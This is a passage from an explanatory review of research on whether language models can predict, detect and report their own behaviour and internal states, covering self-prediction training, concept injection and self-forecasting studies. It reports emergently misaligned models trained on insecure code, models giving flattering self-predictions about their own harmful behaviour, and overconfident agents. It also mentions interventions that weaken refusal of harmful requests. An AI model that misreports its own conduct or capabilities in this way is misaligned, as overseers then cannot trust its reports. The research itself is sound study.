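More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues also compared whole distributions, which comes closer to testing whether a model can report its action probabilities. For example, if a model prompted to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its response 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, the average deviation between Llama's behaviour and its predictions was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. GPT-4o, trained on the same behaviour, predicted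 Llama's responses with a deviation of 21.3. The result is surprising because the training examples recorded only Llama's most likely answer, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

However, Llama never had to state a probability. A model passes this test by answering "a" in 70% of runs, without producing the figure 70%. Any system that reruns its choice and then picks out a letter will automatically match its own distribution, just as every model is f-introspective about a single draw from its policy.

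In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these were answers to hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

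The ability was narrow. The models couldn't predict the third word of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training also didn't consistently improve their performance on less closely related tests, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Winning without looking inward

Suppose every model handles these questions by silently answering the prompt itself and then extracting the letter, which it does correctly 60% of the time. It will score 60% when predicting itself. When predicting another model that gives the same answers half the time, it will score about 30%, plus a few matches by chance. If the other model agrees with it 90% of the time, it will score about 54%. On this account, a model predicts itself best only because no other model's answers match its own as closely.

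Song and colleagues found that similarity between models accounted for what looked like self-knowledge in their grammar tests. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than others do, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. In *Looking Inward*, the outsider was trained on the target's recorded behaviour, which should have helped it correct for the differences between them. The target still predicted itself better, but the experiment didn't include an outsider nearly identical to the target, so it can't show that this advantage comes from more than similarity.

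Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Some layers might work out "Togo", and later ones might extract its second letter, "o". A sceptic could say that training taught the model to read the question as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" That is an ordinary two-step question, except that different models give different answers to the first step. The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't count against this reading, because a model that answers the prompt afresh will use its current behaviour.

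A model that simulates itself can correctly report something informative, such as that it would choose the wealth-seeking option. But anyone can learn the same thing by giving the model the prompt and reading its answer.

A model might also recite a description of itself that it picked up in training. The poor scores before training suggest that these models had no useful description to recite. The retest shows that GPT-4o wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

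Researchers use different controls for these explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train another model on the same record | Patterns that anyone could learn from the record |
| Compare with a near-twin | Similarity between predictor and target |
| Change the behaviour and ask again | Reciting an old self-description |
| Ask the same question about AI systems in general | Repeating common knowledge about AI |
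| Ask about tendencies across many situations | Simulating a single choice |

If the question includes the whole prompt, the first four can't rule out self-simulation, because the model has everything it needs to make the choice again.

Later attempts at cross-prediction have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each was trained on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other. Whichever model the claims were about, the outsider judged them as well as the model itself did.

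Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to estimate how likely a change to a prompt was to alter the answer. A Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could predict its own. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves, so the result depends on the pair of models. Size may also matter, since most of these models are much smaller than Llama 70B, and GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in the original test.

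Even leading models fail some simple questions about their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked whether the added statement would change their answer, both said no. If they had accurately simulated themselves on the altered problem, they would have predicted the mistake.

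In another example, Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to use any of a list of built-in functions. It put the probability at 0.92, because calling the function max() is the usual way to solve that problem. Only one of five sampled solutions used a listed function. Five samples give a rough estimate, but a true rate of 0.92 would almost never produce a result that low. The model seems to have described what programmers usually do.

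*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a third model predicted a model's behaviour better from that model's explanations of its own answers than from explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. This also held for Gemma 3, which doesn't reason before answering, so access to a hidden chain of thought can't fully account for the advantage. But models from other families are also less similar to the target, so the advantage could come from similarity rather than self-knowledge.

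### Predicting a considered answer

Naphade and colleagues tested ten models without training them to predict their own behaviour. In one task, the models predicted the first, second or third word of a response and were right between 38% and 60% of the time.

In another task, a model was shown a text it had written and several paraphrases of a prompt, and had to pick the one that had produced the text. All but one of the models scored between 36% and 47%. These scores are hard to judge because the paper describes five candidate prompts in one place and shows three in another, so guessing would score either 20% or 33%. A fourth task, in which a model wrote clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess, was so easy that every model scored above 90%.

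On average, the models predicted themselves better than they predicted one another (p = 0.021; a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time). But none of the outsiders had trained on the target's behaviour, so this test was much easier to pass than Binder's. Naphade and colleagues also chose tasks on which models give different answers, which prevents success through a shared stock answer but puts any outsider that guesses from its own behaviour at a disadvantage.

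Their most interesting task tested whether a model can predict where its reasoning will lead. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most. Each model gave probabilities for the two options in three ways: after reasoning step by step, immediately, and as an immediate prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning.

They compared these using KL divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution q stands in for another distribution p:

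KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

KL divergence measures how far the model's immediate answer, or its prediction, is from its probabilities after reasoning. It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.5 immediately, predicts that it will give 0.7 after reasoning, and then gives 0.8. The divergence is about 0.19 for the immediate answer and 0.03 for the prediction, so the model has anticipated most of the change. In GPT-5.2, the average divergence was much lower for the predictions than for the immediate answers. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term policy before it reasons.

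All three sets of probabilities are numbers the model wrote down. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can predict what it will later state, but not that the predicted or the stated probability matches how often it would choose A.

The prediction prompt may also have changed how the model approached the dilemma. It described a future version of the model that would reason in detail, and instructed the model to focus on its own biases and tendencies. A person asked to write down what they would think after a week's reflection may just think harder now, which would bring their answer closer to the considered one without any self-knowledge.

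The paper's study of attention in Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. With the prediction prompt, the model's leaning between A and B diverged from its immediate answer at layer 60. There, the last position in the text spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and its attention to itself fell from 0.059 to 0.008. When Naphade and colleagues copied the wider attention pattern into the immediate run, they reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two options. They conjecture that wider attention leads to a "more careful and broad analysis" of the dilemma, which would improve the answer without requiring the model to observe itself. One could test this by asking for an immediate but carefully weighed answer without mentioning the model's future self, or by asking what some other careful reasoner would conclude.

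They also examined how self-prediction might arise in ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with words drawn at random from a list of 50. They then asked it what the first or second word of its answer would be. It had never trained on this kind of question, but it tended to give the word it had learned. However, it could choose only from the 50 words, and the original question was still in the prompt, so a learned link between question and word would be enough to produce the result.

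### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

A model can also acquire a habit from examples that never mention it, and Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models can sometimes describe the habit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts a case in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure. The question it was asked contained no code, so the model couldn't answer by simulating one particular reply.

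*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) looked for a similar effect in GPT-4.1. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make a model toxic in general. The affected models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and further training that reversed the harmful behaviour also lowered these ratings.

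A simple mechanism may be enough to produce these reports. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations, could recover the full behavioural effect. If the same vector makes the model's code less secure and also makes it more likely to describe itself with words like "insecure", the description will match the code even though the model has never examined its code or its habits. A model pushed towards villainous text may also call itself harmful because it describes everything that way. Asking it to rate other AI systems would help to test this explanation.

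In a more controlled experiment, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden weights for five features of a product. Suppose Gregor Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −50, and each feature is scored from 0 to 1. A washing machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.8 totals −20 − 40 = −60. One with noise 0.6 and price 0.4 totals −60 − 20 = −80, so he prefers the first.

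The models were trained only on the choices. In a separate conversation, Atkinson and colleagues asked each model how heavily it had weighted each feature, then compared its answers with weights inferred from its choices. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense about washing machines. It also couldn't look back at earlier choices, and imagining one new choice would reveal little about five weights.

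Qwen3-32B learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report the weights behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned the choices but not how to report the weights. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation with reported weights was negative by the end, which the paper doesn't explain.

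Where the model stored what it learned seemed to matter. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its weights much better when training could change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the information has to be stored early enough for the layers that put it into words to use it. The same limit affects a model's knowledge of its final probabilities, which form near the end of the network.

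Researchers built 32 pairs of models, each trained on one new character, to test whether the reports and the choices had a common source. Both models in a pair chose accurately, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others.

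Few self-report experiments have tested this directly, and the result suggests that the accurate reports depended on what produced the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't establish this for any single model. The preferences were also simple and belonged to fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa. A model that can report what it has learned about these characters may not be able to report its own preferences.

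### Foreseeing conduct and success

People who deploy AI agents want broader forecasts. They might ask how often a model would give in to pressure from a user, or whether it will finish a long task. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) did such things in nine sets of tests, then asked each model to predict its own rates. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject area when the user objected.

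The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Taking the model out of the question made the predictions no worse. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35), and the average of their measured behaviour was a better predictor still (0.53). When a model saw its own past results, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same record reached 0.28.

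Asking about "you" reliably made the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The leading models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on questions about single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between predicted and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this may be because a model processing one prompt computes something close to its response, which training can teach it to use. A rate over many situations doesn't appear in any single computation, so on this account the model can only memorise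 it.

Training a model on its own rates also changed the behaviour it was learning to predict, so some models' predictions partly reflected how they had behaved before the training. A readout that changes the choice it reports has the same problem.

The tests with tool-using agents are harder to interpret. Models differed widely in their behaviour, so self-knowledge could have helped a model predict its own. But the models saw only the start of each task, and a poor forecast might reflect how hard it is to predict a long interaction rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

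Agents also tend to overestimate their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came from overconfident estimates.

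Agents can remain overconfident even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent reviewing completed work estimated a 77% chance of success, when the true rate was 22%. Agents asked to look for bugs tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, but they were still overconfident.

Even an accurate forecast may reflect only how hard the task is. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at an easy task and 1 of 10 at a hard one. If it always forecasts 90% for the easy task and 10% for the hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it can't tell which attempts will fail. An outsider who had seen the same results could make identical forecasts.

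In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by rewarding it when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Some early signs of this second ability appeared in another environment, TextWorld.

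Early forecasts may be of little use in longer research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracks several standard measures of uncertainty while agents search for information, and argues that early readings can't predict failure. Agents often switch to a different line of search partway through, so their early uncertainty may be about a plan they later drop.

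## Can a model notice a change in its own internal state?

A model can forecast its own behaviour without observing anything about its own computation, either by silently making a choice in advance or by knowing which tasks are hard. Researchers can test more directly whether a model observes its computation by changing its activations, leaving the text alone, and asking whether it noticed a change. They can check the answer because they know what they changed, and someone who saw only the text would have no evidence of the change.

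### How concept injection works

Lindsey used this method, concept injection, in experiments that he first published in October 2025. He began by finding a pattern of activations that stands for a concept. He gave a model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations just before it answered. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average activations from those for "bread". The resulting list of numbers, called the concept vector, reflects what is particular to bread.

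Suppose a layer has only two activations. If they are (5, 2) for bread and average (4, 4) for the other words, the concept vector is the difference, (1, −2). To inject it, the experimenter picks a layer and a strength, multiplies the vector by the strength, and adds the result to that layer's activations while the model processes other text. At a strength of 2, activations of (3, 1) become (5, −3), and the later layers compute from these altered activations.

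Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

Another language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model may have only noticed its own odd output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then corrected itself.

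The strength of the injection matters too. The model doesn't detect the concept if the injection is too weak, and the concept takes over the reply if it is too strong. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

### Lindsey's four experiments

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest of the nine models in the experiment, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way up the network. Over 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one. Some versions trained not to refuse requests raised many false alarms. Base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, did no better than expected from their false alarm rate.

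The lack of false alarms makes this good evidence that the injections caused the reports, although Opus 4.1 still failed four times out of five under the best conditions. It did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

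One possible explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought lets it do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

In the second experiment, he injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. He asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Every model performed well above chance on both tasks, so an injection doesn't simply make a model misread the text.

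The third experiment is the most relevant to action probabilities. Users can sometimes write the start of a model's reply, which engineers call prefilling. Lindsey prefilled a reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. Models usually answered that the word was an accident, which requires some estimate of how likely they were to produce it. A model could recalculate this estimate from the text or consult a trace of what it had been about to produce.

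To find out which, Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 was then less likely to deny having meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the bread vector after the word.

The model's judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. But the model need not have looked up a stored probability. It could have reassessed how well "bread" suited the conversation, drawing on the same altered activations through attention, and this would also have led it to rate the word as more natural than before. Lindsey accepts that the model might use anything between the raw text and a finished intention.

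The fourth experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Models copied out a sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations resembled the aquarium vector more when they were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. Promising a reward worked about as well as giving an order. Lindsey notes that this ability may not need introspection, and that the model may partly have been preparing to write about aquariums.

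### Why the default answer is "no"

A model might detect an injection and still report that there was none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and five colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the cause of this failure to report in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. At the setting they used most, Gemma detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts and raised no false alarms. These figures count any claim of detection, even if the model named the wrong concept.

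Chat training may teach models to deny having thoughts. Earlier research found that a model's refusals depend largely on particular directions in its activations, which researchers can remove. At a lower injection strength, removing these directions raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

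Chat training also seems to create this ability, even though it partly hides it. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues also examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate good replies, its false alarms still outnumbered its correct detections. It could distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. When the researchers repeated this training with the preferences shuffled, the ability almost disappeared.

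Macar and colleagues propose a two-stage circuit. In the later layers, "gate" features (small components of the network's activity) promote the answer "No" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features each respond weakly to disturbances in some direction. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report that it detected something.

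Resetting the gates to the values they would have had without the injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. The gates and evidence carriers explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

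Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar suppression in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed. They removed the vector before asking the model about it, so any trace could remain only in the key-value cache. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer.

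With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone who sampled replies would have concluded that the model noticed nothing. The researchers also used the logit lens, which takes the network's final step, where activations become token probabilities, and applies it to each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few. The logit lens treats each layer as though the network ended there, so this shows a leaning toward "yes" inside the network rather than the answer it would output.

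Explaining the mechanism in the prompt changed the model's answer. When the prompt included a document on how later positions can use cached activations, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Text of the same length on other subjects helped much less with this form of the question.

The effect of a prompt is hard to predict, though. When models were asked a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text helped most. The explanatory document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 88.6% with the same document. Results from a single prompt are therefore poor evidence about what a model can detect.

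### A push towards "yes"

Injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" when the model was asked whether it had detected an injected thought, and when it was asked factual questions with obvious negative answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" in both cases. The rise on the factual questions fully accounted for the rise on the question about thoughts, so the apparent detection in this model was a general shift towards agreement.

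Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. Suppose the logit of "No" exceeds that of "Yes" by 12 for the question about breathing underwater and by 4 for the question about injected thoughts, and an injection adds 5 to the logit of "Yes" in both cases. If those are the only two possible answers, the probability of "Yes" rises from almost nothing to 0.1% for the first question and from 2% to 73% for the second, so only the second answer is likely to change.

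Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' control questions partly address this problem. Answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a shift would be hardest to see on those questions. Answers on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points. Answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. The answer to the question about injection shifted by up to 39.1 points, but under several prompts it shifted less than answers to the questions the model often gets wrong. Some of the effect may therefore come from general uncertainty.

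The bias also seems to vary between models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They applied the logit lens to ordinary questions whose answer is no and found that injection lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no". But when the models denied detecting an injected thought, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

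To test the idea of a general push, Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference, then injected its exact opposite. If detection were a push along one "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. With concepts that Gemma detected easily, both injections triggered it in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. This rules out a single direction as the whole explanation, but a disturbance that generally weakened the model's confidence in "no" could also trigger detection in both cases.

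Lederman and Mahowald's other controls are harder to pass because the questions closely resemble the one about injected thoughts. They asked, for instance, whether the model detected an injection into a different model. At many layers the injected model said "yes" to that question as often as to the question about itself, so its claims about itself at those layers are weak evidence. (They had read this control differently in an earlier version of the paper, and now call that analysis incomplete.)

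Even at the layers where the model's answers to the two questions differed, Qwen sometimes agreed with strange claims. At one such setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have an injected thought of its own more often than either, so some detection remains after subtracting its bias toward answering "yes". But an experiment that counts every "yes" as a detection will overstate the model's ability to detect injected thoughts.

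### Noticing something without knowing what

Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7% at each model's best layer, counting only coherent replies. Neither model raised a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. They named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer.

The models' wrong guesses show that they had little information about which concept had been injected. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If a model had partly recognised "ocean", it should sometimes have guessed a related word such as "river" or "beach".

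Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They argue that correct guesses usually occur because the injected vector is still pushing the model to talk about that concept. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt left Qwen's detection rate almost unchanged but sharply reduced how often it mentioned the concept, at least for injections in the middle and later layers.

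The timing of the guesses supports this account. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model seems to have said "apple" early unless the vector had time to steer it towards the right word. In another test, the researchers inserted the concept word into what the model had said earlier in the conversation. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4 points, and never caused a false alarm.

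Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They removed the injected vector before asking the model which of nine concepts it represented, and could still partly recover the concept from the model's answers. They measured this by mutual information, which would be 3.17 bits for perfect identification and zero for guessing. It reached 1.66 bits under the most favourable prompt. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 99.9% when the concept was "programming" and 89% when it was "death", but it never identified cats or bread.

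Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces in the cache that make a word more likely, even if the model hasn't recognised the concept as injected. A model that had just read a page about programming would also favour "programming" on a list. Both findings could therefore be right, since information about the concept survives but may affect the answer in the same way that earlier text normally affects later words. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on largely different parts of the network.

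Models can give a yes-or-no report that something in their internal state is different, but so far they report the content of that state badly. This matters for anyone hoping that a model could report its own probabilities, because a probability is part of the content.

### An unusual state or an altered one?

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections but question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which the model was responding to.

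They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activations unaltered but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that could recognise an injection should have said that there wasn't one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought.

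The two-option version did not let the model answer that the prompt had manipulated it, so the researchers added that as a third option. Llama then did little better than chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed, although it had done fairly well with two options.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar. Their model did about as well when they falsely told it that a concept had been trained into its weights as when they told it the truth. It apparently couldn't identify what kind of intervention had taken place.

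These failures don't show that a model lacks access to its own state. A model with a forced obsession really is in an unusual state, and a person can notice his heart racing without knowing whether coffee or fear caused it. Singh and colleagues also concede that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from. They add that passing their three-way test wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states, since a simple mechanism could learn to recognise the marks of an injection.

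Better evidence would show that some feature of the network represents "my processing is abnormal". Such a feature should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the feature from its usual trigger. If large activations trigger it, they can produce large activations without an intervention and check whether it still responds.

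### Asking where the change was

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun, Kong and Wang, answers several of these objections by asking a model to locate an injected concept. They showed the model ten numbered words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the number of the affected word or "none". The text was the same in every case. They took the permitted reply with the highest logit at the first output position as the answer, so the model could not get clues from words it had already written. A general push towards "yes" wouldn't help it choose among ten positions.

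The experiment used three fairly small models. The table gives their accuracy when the labels were digits in the usual order. The random directions were the same size as the concept vectors but had no meaning.

| Model | Correct position, concept injected | Correct position, random direction injected | Correct "none", nothing injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 1% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7% | 70% |
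| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 93% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. Llama and Gemma did worse with every other set of labels, while Qwen did better with most of them. With the digits shuffled, Llama found the right position only 36% of the time and named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues argue that the random directions count against a general anomaly detector, which should respond to any disturbance of that size. But the comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 it located best and did not select the random directions this way. The models located many other concepts poorly. Lindsey also found random vectors less effective, but Opus 4.1 noticed them in 9 of 100 trials at a high strength.

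The injection was also extreme. The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best results, which meant adding a vector three to six times as large as the activations already there. In Llama and Gemma, they added it after the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect the input word. The injection may therefore have acted more like a bizarre word than a stray thought. The models couldn't find the concept when its name replaced a word in the text, but no ordinary word produces activations as large as the injection did.

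In each model, Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, which carry information between positions. Thirty-two "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. When the researchers set the gate heads to values from an injection at one word and the router heads to values from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%.

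Resetting the gate heads to their undisturbed values suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still carried the position. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the network meets Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation, because it doesn't translate the disturbance directly into an answer. They also reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection, because on Lindsey's definition detecting an internal anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. Singh and colleagues could reply that a network may well filter other kinds of information before answering, so a gate doesn't show that anything in the network is about the network's own states.

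### Training models to detect injections

Training can make detection much more reliable. Macar and colleagues trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to Gemma's activations at one layer, so that Gemma would report injections correctly. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of trials in which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms.

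Rivera and Africa went further by adjusting a model's weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that their model detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2% of them, also without false alarms. The training also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which fits the evidence that refusal and detection interfere with each other.

High scores after training don't show what the original model could do, because training may build a new mechanism for the task. Singh and colleagues leave trained models out of their tests for this reason. This objection applies less to the bias vector, because a fixed list of numbers can't do much computation by itself. The vector also improved detection of injections made at layers above the one where the researchers added it. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly amplifies an existing ability and makes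 the model more likely to report what it detects.

### From a disturbance to an ordinary probability

A mechanism that responds when activations don't fit the context might detect every injected concept but miss changes in a model's ordinary leanings. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, with a probability of 0.7 for A on one occasion and 0.4 on another. The logit of A is 0.85 above that of B in the first case and 0.41 below it in the second. Both states fit the context, so the mechanism wouldn't respond to either.

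Detection also depends on the layer where the injection is made. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at layer 30 but only 3.6% at layer 80. The comparison is rough because the bias towards "yes" also varied by layer. But action probabilities take their final form in the last layers, so the result suggests that these final probabilities are among the hardest states for a model to report.

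Still, the experiments show that a change inside a model can affect what it reports about itself even when the text gives no sign of the change. A model's self-reports therefore need not be guesses from the conversation. The experiments also give less reason to trust a model's denials, since a model can answer "no" while its middle layers favour "yes".

Lindsey's prefilling experiment could be adapted to test whether a model can report its ordinary probabilities, without any injection. Researchers could sample words from the model's own distribution, some with a probability of 0.6 and others 0.05, and then ask the model how likely it had been to say each one. An outside model would estimate the same probabilities from the same text. If the first model's answers matched its logits more closely than the outside model's did, even when the two models were nearly identical, that would be evidence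 that the first was using something other than the text. Geiping's models learned to answer similar questions when trained on them, but none of the injection experiments involved asking a model without that training for such a number.

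## Can a system say why it decided as it did?

Even an accurate probability doesn't give the reason for a choice. Two systems might each refuse a request with probability 0.8, one because it classifies the request as harmful and the other because the request contains the word "poison". To tell them apart from outside, an engineer has to change the request and see whether the probability of refusal changes.

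The table shows how such a test could come out. The probabilities are invented.

| Request | System that judges harm | System that reacts to the word |
|---|---|---|
| How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| What can I feed my neighbour's dog to kill it? | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| How do I keep my dog away from rat poison? | 0.05 | 0.80 |
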